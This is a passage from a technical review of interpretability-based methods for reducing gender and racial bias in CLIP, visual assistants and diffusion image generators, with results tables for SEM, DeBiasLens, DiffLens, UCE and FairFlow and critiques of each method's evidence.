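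| Version | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.139 | 0.114 | 25.0% | 39.6% |
| Median of paraphrases, no autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.087 | 56.3% | 40.0% |
| Median of paraphrases, rebuilt with no features weakened | 0.078 | 0.093 | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| Full version | 0.088 | 0.123 | 49.8% | 52.3% |

Weakening the selected features made both gender and race divergence worse in both models. In ViT-B/16, race divergence was 0.170 with the full version, 0.139 with no features weakened, and 0.143 with no autoencoder, so most of the benefit for race came from averaging paraphrases, which requires no internal analysis.

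Weakening features did help on Waterbirds, and SEM's clearest gains are in worst-group accuracy. The fullest version of SEM raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.0% to 54.5% in ViT-B/16 and from 39.6% to 68.4% in ViT-L/14, while BendVLM reached only 24.0% and 42.1%. SEM lowered overall accuracy by two to three points.

Gains were smaller on a test with photos of people. When the models identified blond hair in CelebA portraits, SEM raised worst-group accuracy from 61.2% to 71.8% in ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 82.0% in ViT-L/14. Both tests measure differences in accuracy between groups, so they don't show that SEM weakens the link between "CEO" and men.

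Much of SEM's gain in accuracy comes from strengthening the features for what the query asks about. Guimard and colleagues tested a version that used gender or background phrases to weaken the biased features but strengthened no others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 43.3% to 8.1% in ViT-B/16 and from 62.4% to 44.5% in ViT-L/14. For hair-color searches in ViT-L/14, the share of correct results fell from 69.9% with both adjustments to 54.5%, compared with 62.2% for the original CLIP.

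SEM may also weaken queries that name a gender. Across 100 professions, it raises the average similarity between pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" from 0.956 to 0.974. Guimard and colleagues count this as a success because they want the profession to stay the same whatever the gender. But someone searching for female doctors needs the two phrases to differ, as they still do with SANER.

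### Correcting attention heads

DeBiasLens and SEM change little inside the model. SEM edits CLIP's final text embeddings, which count as outputs here, and DeBiasLens edits the last layer of an encoder. If an association forms in an earlier layer, both methods can only adjust the result. This weakens An and colleagues' objection that other corrections treat only the surface.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, go further in and correct individual attention heads in the image encoder. They build on the method by Gandelsman and colleagues that splits an image embedding into the contributions of its heads. But they find the heads from the model's mistakes instead of from text descriptions:

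1. Collect labeled photos in which a misleading cue works against the right answer, such as a water bird on land or a woman in a job that the model links with men.
2. Calculate how much each head's contribution favors the right label over a rival, such as "pilot" over "flight attendant".
3. Compare the most influential heads on photos that the model gets wrong with those on photos it gets right. The method assumes that heads that stand out in the wrong answers carry the misleading cue, and that heads that stand out in the right answers recognize the bird or job.
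4. Apply mean ablation to the misleading heads, and strengthen the useful ones.

To strengthen a head, Yeo and colleagues have GPT-4o list visual differences between the two jobs. CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction u, and the head's output z becomes:

z + ((z · u) / (u · u)) u

This doubles the part of z that lies along u.

They tested three sizes of OpenCLIP on generated photos of men and women in 152 occupations, after choosing the heads with photos of 25 other occupations. The score is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points. This table covers the 10 occupations for which each uncorrected model had the largest gaps:

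| Correction | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 36.2 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Selected heads, ablation only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Selected heads, strengthening only | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Selected heads, both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Random heads, both | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

The full method gave the smallest gaps in all three models. As with SEM, strengthening the relevant content helped more than removing the misleading part.

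Random heads also reduced these gaps, giving about two thirds of the improvement in ViT-B/16 and about 85% in ViT-H/14. One reason may be that the test covered only the occupations with the largest gaps, which almost any change to the model is likely to shrink.

The results for all 152 occupations don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the selected heads. In ViT-L/14, the average gap fell from 12.9 to 9.8 points with the selected heads but rose to 14.6 with random ones. In ViT-H/14, it fell from 15.2 to 10.1 with the selected heads and to 15.0 with random ones. On Waterbirds, the selected heads raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 74.6%, and random heads lowered it to 15.2%.

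Finding the right heads therefore matters, but correcting them doesn't always work better than correcting the outputs. Across all the occupations, calibrated projection left slightly smaller average gaps than correcting the selected heads in the two larger models (9.2 points versus 9.8 in ViT-L/14, and 9.4 versus 10.1 in ViT-H/14).

In image searches for the same occupations, the full method lowered ViT-B/16's average gender MaxSkew from 0.299 to 0.219. The test used only the top 10 results, for which chance alone gives about 0.21, so a much lower score could not be expected.

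Yeo and colleagues also tested the heads they had found on real faces from FairFace, using searches for words such as "smart" and "evil". Because these words have no rival job to compare with, the researchers used only ablation.

| Correction | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.313 | 0.301 | 0.133 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.178 |
| Heads picked by reading TextSpan's descriptions | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.139 |
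| Heads picked from the model's mistakes | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.120 |

Ablating the heads reduced the skew in all three models, and calibrated projection did better only in ViT-L/14. The heads were found using generated pictures of people at work, so it is encouraging that ablating them also affected searches of real faces. In two of the three models, choosing heads by reading their text descriptions would have worked equally well.

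The labels this method needs are fairly easy to get. CLIP's own gender predictions were correct for 99% of the generated photos, and using them instead of the real labels gave the same results. The method still needs photos with known occupations, since it learns from the model's mistakes.

### DeBiasLens in visual assistants

An and colleagues also attached DeBiasLens to the image encoders of two visual assistants, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B. They used Girrbach and colleagues' test, which counts the jobs, skills and traits for which an assistant is significantly more likely to answer "yes" for one gender. The results for LLaVA depend heavily on the strength of the correction. MME is a general test of how well a model answers questions about images.

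| Strength | Jobs with a gender gap (of 40) | Skills (of 21) | Traits (of 20) | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 1,440 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1,454 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 1,152 |

At a strength of 0.6, the correction did not lower the MME score but removed the gender gap for only one job. At full strength, it removed more gaps but lowered the MME score by 20%.

The effect on InternVL2 was larger. An and colleagues report 40–50% fewer gender gaps at a strength of 0.6, while the MME score fell by 4%. Most of that drop came from the reasoning part of the test, where the score fell by 11%. By comparison, LoRA lowered MME scores by an average of 14% across five assistants.

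An and colleagues also combine bias reduction and general performance in a single score. DeBiasLens scores 1.54 at a strength of 0.6 and 1.60 at full strength, compared with 1.30 for LoRA and 1.35 for a written reminder. But pruning 5% of the model scores 1.53 without an autoencoder. Training the autoencoder took 1.42 GPU hours, compared with 0.32 for LoRA, even though the autoencoder has 17 million weights to train and LoRA has 302 million. The correction adds almost no time to each answer.

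The tables for the assistants include no comparison with random features, which is a serious gap given the result for CLIP's image encoder. A test on SB-Bench, where the right answer is "cannot be determined", also raises doubt about whether the choice of features matters. At full strength, switching off gender features in InternVL2 raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.9% on gender questions and from 43.1% to 48.5% on age questions. A separate table gives the same four figures for switching off age features, so either An and colleagues copied the values from one table to the other or the choice of features made no difference.

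Higher accuracy on SB-Bench could also reflect general caution, since An and colleagues show examples in which the corrected assistant favors "unknown".

The correction can also fail abruptly. When An and colleagues set all the gender features to negative values instead of zero, InternVL2's score on the perception part of MME dropped from 1,647 to 524, even at a strength of 0.2.

### Steering the language model

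Because an assistant's stereotypes seem to depend more on its language model than on its image encoder, the language model may be a better place to correct them. Sasse and colleagues tried this with PaliGemma 2, a visual assistant from Google that uses the language model Gemma 2. They took autoencoders that Google had already trained on the text-only model and hand-picked 12 features whose descriptions mention fairness, gender equity or gender roles.

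They then pushed the assistant's activations along one feature's direction, using strengths from −40 to 40 and five ways of applying the push. They tested this on the VisoGender pronoun questions and their harder version with false gender descriptions. The table gives results for photos that each show one person, using two versions of the assistant that take images at different resolutions. A gap of zero means equal accuracy for men and women.

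| Version and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, standard | 58.2% | 69.2% | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| Low resolution, false description | 52.4% | 67.8% | −0.85 | 0.36 |
| High resolution, standard | 54.6% | 70.9% | −0.89 | −0.03 |
| High resolution, false description | 50.7% | 62.1% | −0.83 | −0.35 |

The best result, for the high-resolution version, is a real improvement. Before the correction, the model predicted the same gender nearly every time on the standard test, so it was right about 99% of the time for one gender and 10% for the other. Afterward, it was right about 70% of the time for both, still far below LLaVA's nearly perfect accuracy on the same photos.

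In other cases, the correction overshot. On photos of two people paired with a false description, the low-resolution version's gap went from −0.90 to 0.53, so a strong lean toward one gender became a weaker lean toward the other.

One feature, described as "terms related to gender dynamics and equity", gave the best result in seven of the eight tests, but that description doesn't explain the results well. The best setting pushed against the feature in three of those tests and toward it in four. If the feature stood for fairness, the same direction should have worked in all seven.

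Sasse and colleagues also tried asking the model for a fair answer, using five different prompts, and concluded that steering works better. The best prompt left accuracy exactly unchanged in all eight tests. This result may not hold for prompting in general, because they used a base version of PaliGemma 2. Developers are meant to fine-tune that version before use, and it may not follow instructions.

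For each test, the paper reports the best combination of feature, method and strength, chosen on the same photos used for scoring. It reports no results for random features. An assistant that gives nearly everyone the same pronoun could improve under any intervention that disturbs its default answer, so the paper needed a comparison with a random direction, using the same search for the best setting.

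## Can stereotypes be turned down inside an image generator?

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. During training, developers add noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. At each step of generation, the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the model removes some of it. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) notes that the early steps determine the coarse content, including a person's apparent gender.

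A correction can act on the text encoder, as SANER does, or on the denoising network. Within the denoising network, it can target the cross-attention layers, where the picture takes in information from the prompt, or the network's activations. For denoising, older versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, which squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work had shown that adding a vector at the bottleneck can change one aspect of a picture, such as whether a face is smiling.

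### DiffLens: scaling selected features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck. Their method, DiffLens, has three stages:

1. Train the autoencoder on activations from generated images (100,000 of them for Stable Diffusion). It rewrites each activation vector as 32 active features out of 5,120.
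2. Train a small classifier to predict gender, age or race from the activations. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the prediction, and keep the 30 features that contribute most.
3. During generation, multiply the chosen features by a factor β and add the resulting change to the original activations.

The contribution in stage 2 is:

contribution = (s − s′) × average of ∂F/∂s on the way from s′ to s

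Here s is the feature's value, s′ is a baseline such as zero, and F is the classifier's probability for a label such as "male". If a feature rises from 0 to 2 and each unit adds 0.05 to the probability on average, its contribution is 0.10. Averaging over the path from s′ to s helps because when the probability is already near 0 or 1, small changes barely move it, even changes in the features that pushed it there.

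Stage 3 changes the activation vector h to:

h′ = h + Σ (β − 1) s d

The sum runs over the chosen features, and d is the direction each one adds. Anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce stays in h, so reconstruction alone can't reduce the bias here, although it did in DeBiasLens's image encoder.

DiffLens mostly strengthens features instead of switching them off. Shi and colleagues set the factor β to 1.4–1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black". For age and race, the system picks a group at random with equal probability and applies that group's factor. Part of the balance therefore comes from a random choice outside the model, as in Friedrich and colleagues' system.

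The researchers tested Stable Diffusion on four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist), with 500 images each. They measured imbalance with the fairness discrepancy:

FD = √(Σ (share − target share)²)

When the target is an equal share of images for each group, FD is 0 for a perfect balance. If every image shows the same group, FD is 0.71 for two genders, 0.82 for three age groups and 0.87 for four racial groups.

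| Correction | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Learned directions, Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |

For gender, DiffLens lowered the majority gender's average share from about 90% to about 53%, and fine-tuning, which needs no internal analysis, did equally well. For age, DiffLens and learned directions were about equal. For race, DiffLens did much worse than its two best competitors. Shi and colleagues suggest that unbalanced data and the difficulty of defining racial categories contribute to the poor result, and they say that identifying some racial features is still an open problem.

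DiffLens did best on image quality. Its FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real photos, was 113 after the gender correction, compared with 120 for the original model and 161 for the fine-tuned one. The age correction lowered FID to 99. A wider range of ages could explain part of that drop, because FID also improves when images are more varied, and the real photos were a large collection of faces.

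The other test used P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt. DiffLens cut P2's gender FD from 0.226 to 0.002, and Latent Editing, which adds a learned vector to the bottleneck, cut it to 0.003. With 10,000 images per method, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. DiffLens did better than Latent Editing on age (0.401 compared with 0.606) and worse on race (0.447 compared with 0.317).

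### What does the autoencoder contribute?

Shi and colleagues also varied what the correction changes in P2 and how it selects its targets:

| Units changed | Gender FD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 33.4 |
| Original neurons with the highest activation | 0.190 | 34.3 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest activation | 0.303 | 32.7 |
| Original neurons with the highest contribution | 0.072 | 41.7 |
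| Autoencoder features with the highest contribution | 0.002 | 31.9 |

Choosing units by their contribution to the classifier's prediction matters most for balance. This works fairly well even on the original neurons, where it lowers the majority's share to about 55%. The autoencoder mainly protects image quality. Changing its most active features made the gender imbalance worse, so changing just any features doesn't explain the improvement. A comparison with random features would have been useful.

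The selection also depends on labels, which for P2's stage 2 came from FairFace's classifier. The same classifier scored the final results, so the correction could partly exploit its errors.

When Shi and colleagues examined the features by hand, they found some for short hair, mustaches and faces turned to the side, so the features are not purely about gender. Turning up such features may produce more men by making the people in the images look more stereotypically male. An audit that only counts men and women would miss this.

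### Learned directions

Li and colleagues also act on the bottleneck, but without an autoencoder, labels or a classifier. To find a direction for "female", they generate 1,000 pictures with the prompt "a photo of a woman". They add noise to these pictures and have the frozen model remove it with the prompt "a photo of a person", plus a trainable vector c at the bottleneck. Training minimizes:

loss = ‖actual noise − noise predicted from the picture, the neutral prompt and c‖²

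The neutral prompt doesn't specify the person's gender, so c has to supply it. For each picture of a doctor, the system picks the male or female vector with equal probability and adds it at every step.

Vectors for different traits can be added together, as Li and colleagues show with pictures that combine gender, age and race. But combining corrections can weaken them. *RespoDiff* (2025), which describes another method that works on the bottleneck, reports that adding a race correction raised the gender bias score from 0.14 to 0.20. Adjusting the strengths of the two corrections lowered it to 0.15.

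### Editing the cross-attention weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change the model permanently. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices that turn the prompt's embeddings into the "keys" and "values" that cross-attention layers use. A key helps determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and a value carries what the word adds there. If W is the new matrix and W₀ the old one, UCE minimizes:

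Σ ‖Wc − v*‖² over concepts to edit + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over concepts to preserve

Here c is a concept's text embedding. For "doctor", the target v* is W₀(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of "male" and "female". A formula gives the best W directly, and a single edit takes less than a minute.

Finding the right α values takes longer. The system generates test images, uses CLIP to classify them by gender, and adjusts the values for each profession. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the system adds it to the list of concepts to preserve, because correcting "doctor" can otherwise change "teacher".

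This approach acts inside the network and needs access to its weights, but it doesn't locate the part responsible for a stereotype.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 36 professions, with 150 images each. They also added the word "successful" to the prompts, which tends to produce more images of men. A score of 0 means the groups appear equally often, and 1 means every image shows the same group.

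| Test | No correction | UCE | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

On the plain prompts, both methods reduced the majority gender's share from 84% to about 60%. When "successful" was added to the prompts, the share was 76% for UCE and about 62% for learned directions. UCE had corrected the gender associations of the professions but not that of the added word. Gandikota and colleagues report the same weakness. They found that the original model drew men in 50% of its images of "a person" and 88% of its images of "a successful person".

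Learned directions don't depend on the prompt's wording, but they use the same strength for every job. For secretaries, they lowered the gender score only from 0.64 to 0.36, while UCE reached 0.10. Both methods' scores rely on CLIP's labels, which may reflect the same stereotypes as the images.

UCE can edit several traits at once, but Gandikota and colleagues judged its effect on race only by eye because they considered automatic racial labels too unreliable. They also found that correcting one bias can introduce another. The model drew men in 48% of its images of "a black person" but in 96% of those of "a native american person", so increasing the share of Native American doctors could also increase the share of men. *MIST* (2024) tries to limit such side effects by editing only how cross-attention handles the end-of-prompt marker, which summarizes the whole prompt.

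### What do these edits damage?

Balancing a generator's pictures of nurses is of little use if some of them no longer show a nurse. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) counted images that a classifier couldn't recognize as the requested concept. These increased sharply both with methods that edit only the text encoder and with UCE and learned directions, which edit only the denoising network. They attribute this to the two parts having adapted to each other, so that changing one gives the other unfamiliar input. They fine-tune both parts together and report 88% fewer incoherent images.

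This conflicts with the original papers, which describe image quality as nearly unchanged. However, UCE's published quality scores come from models edited to remove artists' styles or nudity, and they were measured on general captions rather than prompts about the corrected professions. An average over general captions could easily hide damage to pictures of nurses.

Steering can also make the images less varied. d'Audiffret and colleagues steer a batch of images toward chosen shares of each group, using text descriptions instead of the labeled images that DiffLens needs. In their example, steering for gender alone made every face look straight ahead from the center of the picture, so they added a second term to restore variety.

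Settings that have nothing to do with gender or race can also affect bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing only a diffusion model's settings for removing noise, such as the number of steps, can increase or reduce its bias. A fair comparison of corrections must therefore keep these settings the same.

### Do the results carry over to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3?

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer that has no bottleneck, so DiffLens and learned directions have no obvious place to act. Shi and colleagues leave transformers to future work. The two models also process words and image patches together in joint attention layers, instead of keeping the prompt separate. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any model with suitable cross-attention layers, but these two models don't have separate ones.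 *RespoDiff* had to move its correction to the text representations when adapting its method to a small version of FLUX.

Gender can still be readable without the bottleneck. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) trained classifiers to predict gender from a middle layer of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that influence how gender and race appear in an image. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race and, during the early steps, replaced one layer's output for the image patches with its output from the other run. The more the picture then resembled the other run's result, the higher the layer scored. Four layers stood out in FLUX (2, 18, 26 and 54), and the researchers chose six in Stable Diffusion 3. They then learned a steering vector for each of these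 layers and added it during the early steps.

They developed the method on 30 occupations and tested it on 100 others, with six images per prompt. The fairness score runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares). These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3:

| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Simple difference between runs, selected layers | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.134 |
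| Learned vectors, random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Learned vectors, selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

Steering at random layers achieved 65–72% of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from learning a good vector and the rest from choosing the layers. The low starting values suggest that the score is an average over occupations. If so, choosing each image's gender by coin flip would give a gender score of only about 0.69 with six images per occupation, which makes 0.597 a strong result.

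FairFlow raised FLUX's gender score from 0.084 to 0.600, the highest of any method tested. In Stable Diffusion 3, the prompt-based Fair Diffusion reached a higher gender score than FairFlow, 0.648, but it lowered the image-quality score from 0.749 to 0.484, while FairFlow lowered it to 0.739. Another internal method, BiasNeuron, which finds and retrains individual neurons, barely changed Stable Diffusion 3's gender score (0.128). FairFlow added 0.06 seconds per image, and Fair Diffusion added 6 seconds.

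Chen and colleagues also found that the representation of a neutral prompt drifts toward the stereotyped version as it passes through Stable Diffusion 3. Steering only the image patches reversed the drift. This suggests that the picture and the text reinforce each other's bias, so correcting the text encoder alone may not be enough. Text-based corrections can still help. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) made FLUX's images of several professions more varied by editing only the prompt's embedding.

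Internal steering therefore also works in transformer-based generators, but with new methods. No one has tested whether DiffLens's main idea, extracting features with a sparse autoencoder, would work equally well in them.

### Finding what a generator omits or exaggerates

Sparse autoencoders can also search for differences that nobody thought to test. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 32,000 features on the output of DINOv2, a model that learned to represent images without labels. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, had four generators draw each caption, and compared how strongly each feature responded to the real and generated pictures:

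δ = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images)

The function σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, so 0.5 means no difference. The researchers count a concept as suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, for example, appeared too rarely in the generated images, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds appeared too often. Kandinsky, one of the four generators, left out pans that the other three produced. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar blind spots (a correlation of 0.82), but version 1.5's correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were only 0.41 and 0.46. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors.

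This method is a black-box audit of the generators, because its autoencoder reads only finished images. It can therefore test closed models, but it can't show which component causes an omission, and it misses anything that DINOv2 represents poorly.

Bohacek and colleagues didn't study social stereotypes, but auditors could run the same comparison on captions about people at work. It might reveal, for example, that a generator leaves out tools when it draws female mechanics. Like other comparisons with training data, this one would miss a stereotype that the generator copies accurately from that data.
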